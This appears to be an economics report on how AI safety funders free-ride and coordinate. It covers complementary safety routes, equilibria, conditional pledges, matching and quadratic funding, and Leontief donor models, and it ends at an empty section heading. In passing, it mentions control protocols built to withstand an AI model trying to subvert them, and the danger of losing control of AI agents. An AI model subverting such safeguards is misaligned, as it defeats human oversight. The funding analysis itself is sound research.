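# Free-riding and coordination among funders of complementary AI safety work

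## Why one funder's best choice depends on the others

AI safety philanthropy is private giving, by foundations and individual donors, that aims to make an AI catastrophe less likely. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), last updated on November 1 by the grantmaking platform Manifund, lists funders that together gave about $566 million in 2025 and are expected to give about $1.85 billion in 2026. These totals count some money twice. The largest funder is Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, which mainly spends the money of Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz.

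These funders mostly choose their grants separately. As a result, a funder may hold back from a project because it expects someone else to pay, or it may add money to a kind of safety work that already has enough while another, equally necessary kind runs short. How much harm a shortage does depends on whether all the kinds of work are in fact necessary, which is open to dispute.

### What the money pays for

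*Our Approach to AI Safety and Security*, by Berger and Oehlsen of Coefficient Giving, singles out three dangers. People could misuse AI, for instance to design biological weapons or to entrench an authoritarian government. Humanity could lose control of advanced AI agents. AI could also change military and information systems too quickly for institutions to react, with a risk of accidental escalation in a crisis. In this report, a *route* is a line of safety work aimed at one way that AI could cause catastrophe.

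Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) describes grantees on several routes. On the technical route, Redwood Research designs safety protocols that should keep working even if an AI model tries to subvert them. On the security route, the think tank RAND has studied how to protect model weights, the learned numbers a thief would need to run the model. On the governance route, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University compiles data on AI investment and semiconductors for policymakers. Some grants serve every route. For example, the training program MATS pairs people early in their careers with experienced mentors, and its alumni work across the field.

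### Complements and substitutes

*AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)* (So8res 2022), by Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, lists many things that must all go right. Researchers must solve the technical problem of alignment, which means getting an AI system to pursue the goals its makers intend. The organization that builds the system must be able to tell a real solution from a fake one under time pressure, and must avoid leaking the technology. It also needs enough time, so rivals must either lag years behind or show restraint. Failure on any one of these could undo success on the others. For example, a good alignment method does little for safety if developers in a hurry leave it out.

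A more modest version of this argument does not depend on Soares's estimate that the chance of ruin is above 90 percent. Berger and Oehlsen point out that evaluations can identify a new system's risks, but reducing those risks takes safeguards. Cybench, a set of tests of AI models' hacking ability, is useful mostly because somebody can act on the results.

Two things are *complements* when having more of one raises the value of adding to the other. Work on separate dangers tends to be complementary. Suppose two independent dangers each have a 50 percent chance of ending in catastrophe, so the chance of escaping both is 25 percent. Work that cuts one danger to 40 percent raises the chance of escape to 30 percent, a gain of five points. But if someone else has already cut the other danger to 10 percent, the same work raises the chance of escape from 45 to 54 percent, a gain of nine points,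 which is nearly twice as much.

Two things are *substitutes* when having more of one reduces the value of adding more of the other. For example, if two safeguards against the same danger each have an independent 50 percent chance of failing, both fail 25 percent of the time. Improving one to a 40 percent failure rate lowers the risk by five percentage points, to 20 percent. If the other safeguard already fails only 10 percent of the time, the same improvement lowers the risk by only one percentage point, from 5 percent to 4.

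Engineers call this kind of layering defense in depth, and much technical safety work follows it. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) describes a stack of alignment techniques, each meant to be sufficient by itself. If ten techniques each failed a tenth of the time, independently, all ten would fail at once in one case out of ten billion. If they always failed under the same conditions, ten would be no better than one. Dung and Mai compared seven techniques against seven general ways of failing and tentatively concluded that the techniques share many of them. They infer that researchers should often favor a technique with unusual weaknesses over a more reliable one that fails when all the others do. So even among substitutes, the best technique to fund depends on which ones already have support.

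Complementarity between routes is therefore an unproven assumption. It looks most plausible across routes (a secure data center does not make the model inside it honest) and least plausible among rival techniques within one route. Even across routes it is partial. Soares concedes that a good enough technical solution might remove the need for well-run AI teams or for global coordination. Soares also grants that multiplying together the chances of solving each problem on the list makes the outlook seem worse than it is, because a society competent enough to solve one is more likely to solve the rest. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a 2026 survey of research into the internal workings of AI models, suggests that partial understanding plus strong behavioral safeguards may already be enough for general AI services, which would mean that work on safeguards can replace some of the work on understanding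 models.

Routes can also conflict, so extra money for one could make another harder. *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026), an essay by the computer scientist Boaz Barak, gives the example of restricting access to the most capable models, which helps against misuse but also concentrates power among the few who keep access.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) expresses catastrophic risk as a general function of four scores, for autonomous misalignment, misuse, organizational failure and competitive pressure, without specifying the function's form. It doesn't assume that these pathways are independent or treat the scores as calibrated probabilities. That seems about right given what is currently known, but it means any advice to funders that relies on one particular function needs a caveat.

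### A small example

The *weakest-link rule* is the most extreme function and the simplest to reason with. Under it, overall safety equals the level of the least advanced route, so progress on any other route adds nothing. Economists call preferences of this shape Leontief preferences.

Suppose there are only two routes. Route A has $60 million and route B has $30 million, and a dollar buys the same amount of progress on either. The level of safety is the lower of the two, 30. A funder with $10 million who wants to raise it as far as possible should compare the routes by *marginal value*, the additional good that the next dollar does, and not by their general importance. The next dollar raises the minimum only if it goes to B, so the whole $10 million should go there, which lifts the level of safety to 40.

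Now suppose that another donor has already promised B a further $30 million. Both routes will then stand at 60, and the same funder, with the same money and goal, should give $5 million to each, which raises the minimum to 65. Giving everything to B, which was the best choice without that promise, would now achieve nothing, because the minimum would stay at 60.

| Where the $10 million goes | Level of safety without the other donor's promise | Level of safety with the promise |
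|---|---|---|
| All to A | 30 | 60 |
| $5 million to each | 35 | 65 |
| All to B | 40 | 60 |

A funder's *best response* is the choice that serves it best, given what the others do. A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of choices in which everyone is making a best response, so nobody can do better by changing only their own choice. Here, it is a Nash equilibrium for the funder to give $5 million to each route and the other donor to give $30 million to B. It is also a Nash equilibrium for the funder to give $10 million to B and the other donor to give $25 million to B and $5 million to A. Both bring the level of safety to 65, but coordinating on either one is hard. If the two donors act at the same time and look only at the published totals of 60 and 30, both will put everything into B. Route A then stays at 60 while route B reaches 70, so the level of safety is 60, which the larger donor would have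 achieved alone.

The weakest-link rule may be too strict. *When causes multiply*, an essay on how to divide resources among causes, considers a milder form of complementarity in which the contributions of two causes multiply. It argues that money should go to whichever cause does most per dollar if results add up, but to both causes if results multiply, in proportion to each one's output elasticity (the percentage gain in the overall result from one percent more input). If the level of safety is the square root of A times B, routes A and B have equal elasticities. Without the promise, B should still get the whole $10 million. With the promise, an even split still gives 65, while putting everything into one route gives 64.8. That mistake wasted the entire grant under the weakest-link rule, but here it wastes about 4 percent of it.

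If the benefits of routes A and B simply added together and each dollar did as much good as the last, the other donor's promise would not affect a funder's best choice. But returns usually diminish, because a route's first million tends to go to its best projects. When they do, another donor's gift to B makes B a less attractive place for the next dollar, even if the routes do not interact. If the routes are complementary, the gift to B also makes A more attractive.

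A commenter on the essay fairly objected to using such models for whole causes. A donor who moves a worldwide total by one percent barely changes the value of anything else, so diminishing returns within each cause matter far more than multiplication between causes. The objection is weaker where a few funders supply much of the money, as in AI safety philanthropy, though companies and governments also pay for safety work and no foundation controls what they spend.

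Dollars spent are also only a proxy for progress. In September 2026, Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* named staff time as the main limit on the funder's growth. A route's *funding gap* is the additional money it could use well. A route can be far behind and still have a small funding gap when there are too few people or sound projects to fund.

### Too little money, or money in the wrong place

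In the example, the $10 million was going to safety work in any case, and the only question was where. This is the *allocation problem*, in which money already set aside for giving is badly divided among routes. It can arise even between funders who agree about everything, simply because neither knows what the other will do.

The *contribution problem* is that funders give too little in total, because each gains from what the others give. It arises because safety is a *public good*, meaning that it protects everyone, whether or not they paid, and that protecting one person doesn't reduce the protection available to others. *Free-riding* means giving less because others are expected to pay. A foundation that free-rides usually spends the money on another cause instead of keeping it.

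Suppose two funders both care about AI safety, but one's favorite cause is global health and the other's is animal welfare. Each has $1 million to give, and each thinks that $1 million of safety work, whoever pays for it, does 0.6 times as much good as $1 million for its own favorite cause. If both pay for safety, each gets 1.2 by its own values. If neither does, each gets 1. If only one pays, it gets 0.6 and the other gets 1.6. Each funder does better by not paying, whatever the other does, so the only Nash equilibrium is the one in which neither pays, and both are worse off than if both had paid. This result depends on the funders' disagreement about causes, not on complementarity. If they ranked all causes alike, neither would have a reason to leave safety for the other to fund.

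The usual economic model of a public good adds up what everyone gives. *From weakest-link to best-shot* (Hirshleifer, 1983) describes other possibilities, including the original weakest-link rule, in which the public gets only the smallest of the amounts that individuals provide. Under that rule, any individual can limit what everyone gets by giving little. AI safety funders are in a different position, because the minimum is taken across routes, not individuals, and any funder can, in principle, pay into any route. A funder who gives little can do less damage when others are able to make up the shortfall.

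The two problems call for different remedies. A funder might address the contribution problem with a conditional pledge, a promise to give that takes effect only if others give a stated amount. Sharing grant plans early or deciding jointly would help more with the allocation problem. A remedy for one problem may not solve the other. A pledge that drew another $20 million into route A, with A at 60 and B at 30, would leave the level of safety at 30. Sharing plans would have prevented the overshoot in B, but it would not have raised any more money. It may even reduce giving, since a donor who learns that someone else will fill a gap has a reason not to give. The charity evaluator GiveWell has called this difficulty the “giver’s dilemma”.

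Both complaints occur in practice, sometimes in the same document. Coefficient Giving estimated in 2025 that philanthropy for climate risk mitigation was about 20 times as large as philanthropy for AI safety and security, and called the field underfunded relative to the risks. It also admitted that it had been slow to act on the rising returns to technical safety work, and said other funders could probably find valuable gaps that it had missed. The climate comparison is weak evidence of a contribution problem, because it does not show how much either field should get and comes from an organization that recruits and advises donors. The admission of slowness is better evidence of an allocation problem, because it concerns a specific kind of work that one funder was late to support.

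There are several kinds of evidence on how funders behave and what might help. Economists have modelled how much independent givers contribute and how they divide the money. Experiments and field studies record how donors respond to one another's gifts. Funders have written rules for sharing a funding gap and for limiting their share of a grantee's budget, and some now run joint grant rounds. Grant records show who has paid for what. The models can establish what follows if routes are complementary, but not whether the routes in AI safety are complementary.

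## Models of how much independent funders give

Economists have mostly modelled the contribution problem using households that give to charity. The same models apply to foundations if a foundation's spending on other causes takes the place of a household's private spending.

### The standard model

*On the private provision of public goods* (Bergstrom, Blume and Varian, 1986) sets out the model that most later work builds on. Each giver has a fixed income and divides it between private spending and a gift to a public good. The amount of the public good is the sum of the gifts. Givers care about that total but not about who paid for it, and each takes the others' gifts as given. Under weak assumptions, the model has exactly one Nash equilibrium.

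Suppose two foundations have $60 million each, and each judges an outcome by multiplying the money it has left for its other causes by the total spent on safety. If one foundation gives g′ million, the other chooses its gift g to maximize (60 − g)(g + g′). The product is largest when the two factors are equal, so the foundation gives until safety has as much money in total as its other causes. In equilibrium each gives $20 million, safety gets $40 million, and each foundation scores 40 × 40 = 1,600. If both gave $30 million, each would score 30 × 60 = 1,800. But a foundation that expects the other to give $30 million does better by giving $15 million, for a score of 45 × 45 = 2,025.

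The best-known result of the model is neutrality, which means that moving money between contributors doesn't change the total they give. If $10 million moves from one foundation to the other, leaving them with $50 million and $70 million, the poorer one gives $10 million and the richer one $30 million. Safety still gets $40 million, and each foundation still has $40 million for its other causes. Faias, Moreno-García and Myles (2020), in *Bergstrom, Blume, and Varian*, credit the first version of this result to a 1983 paper by Warr. They explain that it holds as long as the money moves between contributors and none of them loses more than they were giving.

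For the same reason, a new donor's money crowds out much of what the foundations give. If another donor adds $10 million, each foundation cuts its gift from $20 million to about $16.7 million, and total safety spending rises by only $3.3 million. The foundations give the other $6.7 million to their other causes.

Free-riding is more extreme when a funder's other causes do not have diminishing returns. Varian shows in *System Reliability and Free Riding* that in this case only the contributor with the highest ratio of benefit to cost gives anything. Suppose one foundation values a total of $G million for safety as much as $100 ln G million for its other causes, where ln is the natural logarithm, and a second foundation values it as much as $80 ln G million for its own. Another $1 million for safety is then worth about $100/G million to the first and $80/G million to the second. The first gives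 until the total reaches $100 million. The second would have stopped at $80 million, so it gives nothing. Counting the benefit to both, the best total would be $180 million.

This model describes ordinary charity poorly. Andreoni (1988) showed in *Privately provided public goods in a large economy* that, under the model, the share of people who give falls toward zero as the economy grows. He concluded that the model has little predictive power unless it includes other motives. In later work he added one, *warm glow*, which is the satisfaction of having given. People who feel it don't treat someone else's dollar as a perfect replacement for their own, so they cut back less when others give. AI safety funders are few and large, and they probably watch each other's totals more closely than households do. But they may also want credit, or influence over a grantee, so it seems safer to treat the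 crowding out the model predicts as an upper limit than as a forecast.

If each route is a separate public good, the model still determines how much money each one gets, but not who pays for it. Faias and colleagues describe a result by Cornes and Itaya (2010) for givers who support different goods. Suppose one funder pays only for technical work, another pays only for governance, and a generalist pays for both. If money moves from the technical funder to the governance funder, the technical funder cuts its grants and the governance funder raises its own. The generalist then moves the same amount from governance to technical work, and neither total changes. Without the generalist, the transfer would have shifted money from technical work to governance.

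### When each contributor is one link

In the standard model, one contributor can always stand in for another. Hirshleifer's 1983 weakest-link model removes that possibility. Its main example is a low-lying island where each resident builds a dyke along their own stretch of coast, and the sea floods everyone once it rises above the lowest dyke.

Brooks's *Weak Links in the Theory of Weakest-Link Public Goods* reproduces a textbook version with two residents. A dyke costs its builder 1, and each resident gets a benefit of 2, but only if both build. Each therefore gains 1 if both build, while a resident who builds alone loses 1. A resident who doesn't build gets 0 whatever the neighbor does. Each resident does best by matching the neighbor's choice, so both building and neither building are Nash equilibria. A resident can't profit by leaving the work to the neighbor, because one dyke without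 the other protects nobody.

*Weak links, good shots and other public good games* (Cornes and Hartley, 2007) shows that if dykes can have any height, every common height from zero up to the one the least eager resident would choose is an equilibrium. Varian adds that if the residents are identical, the highest equilibrium is also the best outcome for the group, however many residents there are. So the weakest-link rule can remove the incentive to free-ride, but the residents still have to settle on a good height. Hirshleifer thought they would naturally choose the highest equilibrium, but Cornes and Hartley note that experiments have not supported this.

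The result does not carry over directly to AI safety, where each route is a link and any funder can pay for any route. If one funder gives nothing to governance, another can still fund it, so free-riding is possible again.

Brooks argues that even the island does not fit the model. If the island is a square and two residents own half each, each has a coast as long as two sides of the square. A resident who distrusts the neighbor can add a wall along the border, one side long, and stay dry whatever the neighbor does. This raises the resident's cost by half. An AI safety funder can't wall off its own part of the world, but it can do something similar by funding the other funder's share of the work as well as its own.

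### How a grant to one route changes the case for another

Under a milder form of complementarity, both routes must succeed, and they succeed independently. The chance of avoiding catastrophe is then P = pA(a) × pB(b), where a and b are the total amounts spent on routes A and B, and pA(a) and pB(b) are their chances of success.

The value of the next dollar for A is pA′(a) × pB(b), where pA′(a) is the rate at which money improves A's chance. The next dollar for A does less good when another funder gives to A, because returns diminish and pA′(a) falls, but it does more good when another funder gives to B, because pB(b) rises.

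For example, suppose a route with x million dollars has an x/(x + 50) chance of success. With $50 million on each route, each has a 50 percent chance, so P is 25 percent. Another $1 million for either route would add about 0.25 percentage points to P. If another funder then gives A $50 million, the next million for A adds only about 0.11 points, while the next million for B adds about 0.33. The grant therefore gives A's supporters a reason to give less and B's supporters a reason to give more.

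Cornes and Hartley find a similar tension in a model where each contributor supplies one component and the components are partial complements. When others give more, a contributor is better off, which tends to shift some of their money from the gift to private spending. But each unit of their gift also achieves more, which tends to increase the gift. If the complementarity is strong enough, contributors give more when others do.

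### Two funders and two routes

To see how much free-riding remains when the weakest-link rule holds but any funder can pay for any route, consider two identical funders. Each values safety level Q as much as $100 ln Q million spent on its other causes, where Q is the lower of A and B. Each unit of either route costs $1 million, so raising Q by one unit costs $2 million because both routes have to advance. That extra unit is worth about $100/Q million to each funder.

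Together, the funders gain 200/Q from another unit of Q, so they should keep funding work until 200/Q = 2, which gives Q = 100. If they split the $200 million cost evenly, each has a payoff of 100 ln 100 − 100, or about 361.

If the funders decide separately and both pay for both routes, a funder that cuts one unit from each route saves $2 million and loses 100/Q in safety. It gains by cutting when Q is above 50 and by adding a unit to each route when Q is below 50, so the only equilibrium level is 50, half of the optimum. If they split the cost evenly, each funder's payoff is 100 ln 50 − 50, or about 341.

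Suppose instead that the funders specialize, with one paying for all of A and the other for all of B. A funder that cuts its own route by one unit saves $1 million but loses 100/Q, so it has no reason to cut unless Q is above 100. A funder acting alone can raise Q only by paying for another unit of both routes, which costs $2 million and is worthwhile only if Q is below 50. Every level of Q from 50 to 100 is therefore an equilibrium.

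| Who pays | Level of safety (Q) | Each funder pays ($ million) | Each funder's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both funders pay for both routes | 50 | 50 | 341 |
| One route each, lowest equilibrium | 50 | 50 | 341 |
| One route each, a middle equilibrium | 75 | 75 | 357 |
| One route each, highest equilibrium | 100 | 100 | 361 |

Specialization thus replaces the free-riding problem with one of agreeing on a level, which should be easier because both funders prefer 100 to anything lower. But both funders must specialize completely. If even one pays into both routes, it gains by cutting its contributions to both whenever Q is above 50.

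The optimum of 100 counts the benefit of safety twice, once for each funder. That is reasonable if each would otherwise spend its money on causes the other doesn't care about. If they agreed about all causes, they would count the benefit only once, and the optimum would be 50. Specialization could then keep them above 50, because a funder that cut only its own route would save $1 million but lose safety worth more than that.

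### What weakens the case for specialization

The range from 50 to 100 exists only under the strict weakest-link rule. If Q is instead the square root of AB, then 100 ln Q equals 50 ln A + 50 ln B. Every funder stops paying for a route once it reaches 50, no matter who has paid for it, so specialization makes no difference.

Very strong complementarity doesn't make the result hold either. Cornes and Hartley studied a family of functions that approach the minimum. Under their assumptions about preferences, each function short of the minimum has a single equilibrium. As the functions approach the minimum, the giving of n identical contributors approaches the level at which another unit of the public good is worth, to each of them, n times what they each pay toward it. In the two-funder example, that level is 50, the bottom of the range.

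To see why, we can replace the minimum with the smooth average Q = ((A⁻¹⁰ + B⁻¹⁰)/2)^(−1/10), which is never more than about 7 percent above the minimum. If both routes are at 100, the funder that pays for A gains about $4 million by cutting it to 84, because the first units it cuts lower Q by only about half a unit each. The other funder then has a reason to cut B even further, and they continue until both routes reach 50. The first cuts gain the funders little, so two funders on good terms might well keep a promise to stay at 100, even though each would gain by breaking it.

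Unequal values also shrink the range of equilibria. If one funder values safety at 100 ln Q and the other at 60 ln Q, the second starts to cut spending on its route when Q passes 60. Only levels from 50 to 60 are equilibria, all below the joint optimum of 80. If the second funder's value is only 40 ln Q, the two no longer pay for one route each. The second would not fund its route past 40, but the first is willing to pay for both routes up to 50. In equilibrium, the first pays the whole $100 million and the second gives nothing.

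When several funders share a route, they can free-ride on each other again. With four identical funders, two on each route, the equilibrium range is still 50 to 100, but the optimum rises to 200. With four funders and four routes, one funder on each, the optimum is 100 and the funders can reach it, although the equilibrium range now starts at 25. Specialization therefore works best when there are at least as many necessary routes as funders.

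A funder may also doubt that the other will give as much as it agreed to. Suppose a funder specializing in A thinks B has an 80 percent chance of reaching 100 and a 20 percent chance of stopping at 50. Spending on A beyond 50 helps only if B reaches 100, so another unit is worth 0.8 × 100/A, and the funder stops at 80. If the other funder anticipates this, it has no reason to take B to 100 either. In *Voluntary Provision of Public Goods with Private Information*, Barbieri and Malueg analyze a weakest-link game in which contributors know their own costs but not each other's. They find several equilibria, and even the best is inefficient.

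Letting one funder go first doesn't reliably help. Varian shows that when each contributor controls one link, moving in turn leads to the highest equilibrium, because the first mover knows that the other will match its effort up to the level that the less eager of them wants. In the two-funder example, the first mover could put $100 million into A, wait for the other to bring B up to the same level, and end with a payoff of 361. But if it could commit to giving nothing, the other would fund both routes up to $50 million each, leaving the first mover with a payoff of about 391. Varian's *Sequential Provision of Public Goods* similarly finds that, in the standard model, less of the public good may be supplied if the contributor who values it most moves first.

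### Conditional pledges and assurance contracts

In the two-funder example, one funder could pledge $50 million to each route on the condition that the other gives the same. If the other accepts, both routes receive $100 million. Each funder pays $100 million in total, and its payoff rises from about 341 to about 361. Unlike specialization, the pledge still works if the routes are only partial complements, because it fixes the amounts directly.

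The pledge works only if the other funder expects to do worse by refusing it. If that funder refuses, the pledge lapses and both decide separately again. Q will then be 50, but the example does not determine how they split the $100 million cost. The offer therefore appeals only to a funder that expects to pay more than about $31 million without it. A funder that expects to pay half should accept, but one that expects the other to pay everything should refuse, because it would get 391 by giving nothing. This is a particular problem for a dominant funder, because smaller funders have little reason to accept its conditions if they believe it will fill every important gap anyway.

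An *assurance contract* extends the idea to many donors. Each pledges to pay only if the pledges reach a stated total or number of signers. This removes the fear of paying for a project that fails because others held back. If the contract fixes each donor's share and requires every signature, a donor who prefers the completed deal to no deal loses nothing by signing.

If a contract requires many donors to all sign, a single refusal blocks it. Lowering the requirement removes that veto but lets some donors free-ride. For example, if a contract needs ten signatures and twelve donors would benefit, it is an equilibrium for ten to sign and two to benefit for free. Each of the ten has a reason to stay in because the contract would fail without them, but all twelve would rather be one of the two who don't pay. It is also an equilibrium for nobody to sign, since a single signature would change nothing.

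Under the weakest-link rule, a contract does not have to cover every route. Suppose the two funders sign a contract to put $50 million each into A, with no terms for B. Once A is certain to reach 100, another unit of Q requires only another unit of B, which costs $1 million. Either funder is willing to pay that until Q reaches 100, though they may still argue over which of them should. If Q were instead the square root of the product of A and B, B would stay at 50 because, given how the funders value Q, the money in A would not make them more willing to fund B. A contract that names amounts for both routes is safer when nobody knows how strong the complementarity is.

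Such a contract is harder to write than the example suggests, because each funder must be able to observe what the other has spent, and both must agree on what counts as spending on A. A funder can also bargain with $50 million that it was going to give to B anyway. Neither the threat nor the increase in giving is real then, and the other funder can't easily tell.

### Conditional matching offers

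Unlike most conditional pledges, matching doesn't fix the amount in advance, because one funder gives in proportion to what others give. If one funder promises $1 to route A for every $1 that a second funder gives to route B, each unit of Q costs the second funder only $1 million. The second funder will pay for B until 100/Q = 1, so both routes reach 100 and each funder again has a payoff of about 361. This also works when Q is the square root of A times B, because the offer makes the two routes rise together.

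Both funders could instead subsidize each other's gifts. Faias and colleagues report Varian's finding that two contributors can both gain from doing so, and that well-chosen subsidy rates lead to a *Lindahl equilibrium*, where each person pays a share of the price that matches their own benefit, so everyone wants the same quantity. In the example, each funder would pay $1 million of the $2 million cost of a unit of Q, and both would want 100 units. Faias and colleagues also report Liu's (2019) result that small matching grants always leave everyone better off if everyone is already contributing, and may do so if some are not.

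A fixed match rate is a cruder tool. *A Flexible Design for Funding Public Goods* (Buterin, Hitzig and Weyl, 2018) notes that matching programs often set their rates and limits arbitrarily. New York City, for example, matched small campaign contributions six to one, up to $175. One to one is the right rate for two identical funders with two routes, but the right rate changes with the number of funders and how much each values safety. Funders who would pay less under a higher match also have a reason to understate how much they value safety.

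Conitzer and Sandholm took the idea furthest, in work published in 2004 and 2011. *Coordinating Charitable Donations* (Brandt, Greger and colleagues, 2023) describes their design as one in which donors can make offers that depend on both how much others give and which charities they give to. The design includes a formal language for these offers, and Conitzer and Sandholm study how hard it is to compute which donations should follow. With such a language, an AI safety funder could offer $1 million to a security project for every $2 million that others give to alignment research, up to a limit of $20 million. One offer can therefore cover both the amount given and its division among routes.

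Someone still has to turn the offers into payments. If two funders each promise only to match the other, they can keep both promises by giving nothing or by giving $50 million each. A clearinghouse can choose the larger amount if both offers have limits. Without a clearinghouse, each funder may wait for the other to give first. Brandt and colleagues set aside the contribution problem and study donors whose budgets are already fixed.

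### Quadratic funding

Quadratic funding is a rule for subsidizing many projects at once without deciding centrally which ones deserve it. Buterin and colleagues propose that a project should receive the square of the sum of the square roots of its contributions:

F = (√c₁ + √c₂ + … + √cₙ)²

Here F is the project's total funding, and c₁ to cₙ are the amounts its n contributors give. If four people give $1 each, the project receives (1 + 1 + 1 + 1)² = $16, of which $12 is subsidy. If one person gives $4, the project receives only $4. The rule subsidizes many small contributions more than one large one because small contributors have the strongest incentive to free-ride.

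The square roots give each contributor the right incentive at the margin. When a person adds a little to a contribution of c, the project's funding, F, rises by √F/√c times as much. Raising F by $1 therefore costs that person √c/√F dollars, and they keep giving until this cost equals their own benefit from another dollar of funding. The sum of √c over all contributors is √F, so these personal costs add up to $1. The contributors' combined benefit from another dollar of funding is therefore also $1, which is the condition for an efficient total.

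Suppose two identical funders each value a single public good at 100 ln F, where F is total funding in millions of dollars. Under the rule, F is 200, with each funder paying $50 million and the sponsor paying the other $100 million. Without the subsidy, the two funders would give only $100 million in total. The rule's main advantage over a match rate chosen in advance is that the sponsor does not need to know how much either funder values the good.

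*Fair Decisions through Plurality*, a 2025 paper on quadratic funding, points out that the sponsor must supply a pool of subsidy money, because with two or more contributors the award always exceeds what they gave. The paper also examines a modified version called CO-QF on a crowdfunding platform, where the community favored it for distributing money. Buterin and colleagues cover the shortfall in their model with taxes that do not affect anyone's behavior. Philanthropists cannot levy such taxes, so somebody has to donate the pool, and each funder would prefer that somebody else did. Quadratic funding is therefore more useful to a large funder that has already decided to spend a sum and wants others to help direct it than to a group of funders who are each waiting for the others to give.

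The proof that the rule is efficient also assumes that public goods do not interact, so it does not cover complementary routes. In the two-funder example, applying the rule to each route separately can still produce the right result. If each funder puts $25 million into each route, each route receives (√25 + √25)² = $100 million. Another unit of either A or B then costs each funder $0.5 million. Raising Q by one unit requires one more unit of both, so it costs each funder $1 million, exactly what it is worth to them at Q = 100.

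That equilibrium requires each funder to foresee what both routes will receive. If donors misjudge this, the subsidy can enlarge the mistake, because it depends on how many supporters a route has rather than how much more money it needs. Suppose ten donors each give $1 million to A and three each give $1 million to B. With the subsidy, A receives $100 million and B receives $9 million. Under the weakest-link rule, the $90 million subsidy for A is almost entirely wasted. Another $1 million donor would add $21 million to A but only $7 million to B. Donors who understood the rule and knew both totals would still choose B, but donors who judged a gift by how much subsidy it attracts would choose A. If the sponsor's pool is limited, subsidizing A may also leave less for B.

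Collusion is a more familiar weakness of quadratic funding. *Quadratic Funding and Matching Funds Requirements* (2020) considers two contributors, each with their own project. If each gives $1 million to their own project, each project receives $1 million and there is no subsidy. If both instead split their money equally between the projects, each project receives (√0.5 + √0.5)² = $2 million, so the subsidy doubles their money even though nothing shows that anyone else wanted either project.

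Either partner can gain by breaking such a deal. If one puts the whole $1 million into their own project while the other keeps to the deal, the cheater's project receives about $2.9 million and the other's only $0.5 million. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each partner does better by cheating whatever the other does. That gives some protection against collusion between strangers who meet once, but less among AI safety funders, who deal with one another repeatedly and can punish cheating. Larger groups can also profit from colluding even if some members cheat. A limited subsidy pool reduces the temptation because there is less to win.

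A single donor can get a similar result with false identities. Someone who divides $1 million equally among four invented donors turns it into $4 million. Buterin and colleagues assume in their main model that the sponsor can verify each contributor's identity. Verification is easier with a few foundations than with an anonymous crowd, but one wealthy person may give through several legal entities. Collusion can also be hard to distinguish from ordinary coordination. Two funders who share their plans and agree to support each other's preferred routes may be fixing an allocation problem, or they may be drawing a subsidy that neither route deserves.

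## Models of how funders divide fixed budgets among routes

Funders who have decided how much to spend on safety still have to divide the money among routes. *Coordinating charitable donations with Leontief preferences* (Brandt, Greger and colleagues, 2025, final version) models this fixed-budget problem for public goods that complement one another, such as security and transportation in a city. The model applies to AI safety only to the extent that the routes are also complements.

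Brandl, Brandt and colleagues note in *Funding Public Projects* (2020) that Coefficient Giving called on academics in 2017 to develop ways for philanthropic organizations to coordinate their giving.

### The equilibrium division

In the model, donor i has a budget Cᵢ and puts a weight vᵢₓ on each charity x. The weight is zero if the donor doesn't value the charity. If δ(x) is the total that charity x receives from everyone, the donor's utility, which measures how good the result is by that donor's own values, is

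uᵢ = min δ(x)/vᵢₓ, taken over every charity x with vᵢₓ > 0

This is the weakest-link rule again, except that each donor has its own list of charities and its own weights. For a donor that gives security a weight of 2 and governance a weight of 1, the two are balanced when security has twice as much money as governance.

Brandt and colleagues illustrate the problem with two donors and four charities. One donor has $900 and values charities A, B and C equally. The other has $100 and values C and D equally. A central organization could collect the $1,000 and give each charity $250, but then at least $150 of the $900 donor's money would go to D, which that donor doesn't value. If each donor instead splits their own budget evenly, C gets $350 and D gets only $50. The $100 donor would regret this, because C already had $300 from the other donor. Moving $50 from C to D doubles the $100 donor's utility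 without reducing the $900 donor's.

| Division | A | B | C | D | Utility of the $900 donor | Utility of the $100 donor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Central organization | 250 | 250 | 250 | 250 | 250 | 250 |
| Each donor splits evenly | 300 | 300 | 350 | 50 | 300 | 50 |
| Equilibrium | 300 | 300 | 300 | 100 | 300 | 100 |

The central division is the best of the three for the $100 donor, but the $900 donor would do better by leaving and giving alone. In the equilibrium, neither donor can gain by changing their own gifts.

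### Why the equilibrium is unique, efficient and hard to manipulate

A division is an equilibrium exactly when every donor gives only to charities that are tied for lowest on that donor's weighted list. A donor who gave to any other charity could do better by moving a little of that money to the lowest ones.

Brandt and colleagues prove that only one set of totals meets this condition. Suppose there were a second equilibrium in which some charities, the "winners", received more than in the first. Any donor who pays into a winner in the second equilibrium has that winner among their lowest charities. Since the winner has more money than before, the donor's minimum has risen. Every charity that was at the donor's minimum in the first equilibrium must therefore have risen too, so all of them are winners. The donor paid only into those charities in the first equilibrium, so their whole budget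 already went to winners. Since this is true of every donor who pays into winners in the second equilibrium, the winners can't have received more in total than in the first, which contradicts the assumption that each of them did.

A similar argument shows why donors don't gain by lying about their weights when a central organizer computes the equilibrium from their reports. Suppose a group of donors lies and every member gains by their true weights. Then every charity the members funded when they were honest must now receive more in total, but those charities were already getting the members' whole budgets. The honest donors behave as before, which leads to the same contradiction. Economists call such a rule *group-strategyproof*. A group also can't gain by agreeing to redirect its gifts while everyone else's stay the same.

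The equilibrium is also *Pareto efficient*, meaning no other division would make one donor better off without making another worse off. In equilibrium, each dollar goes to a charity that sets its donor's minimum, so under any other division the donor's utility can't grow by a larger factor than that charity's funding. Averaged over all the dollars, the growth factor of the charities' funding can't exceed 1, because the total is fixed. The donors' average growth factor, weighted by budget, therefore can't exceed 1 either, so if one donor gains, another must lose. In the example, moving from the equilibrium to the central division multiplies the $900 donor's utility by 0.83 and the $100 donor's by 2.5, and the weighted average is exactly 1.

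A geometric mean is never larger than the ordinary mean of the same numbers. The equilibrium therefore also maximizes the product of the donors' utilities, with each utility raised to the power of that donor's budget. Economists call this product *Nash welfare*. A donor with nine times the money has nine times the weight in it, so the equilibrium is much closer to what the $900 donor would choose.

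Only the totals are unique, so funders who value the same routes may still have to settle who pays for which.

### Two funders and three routes

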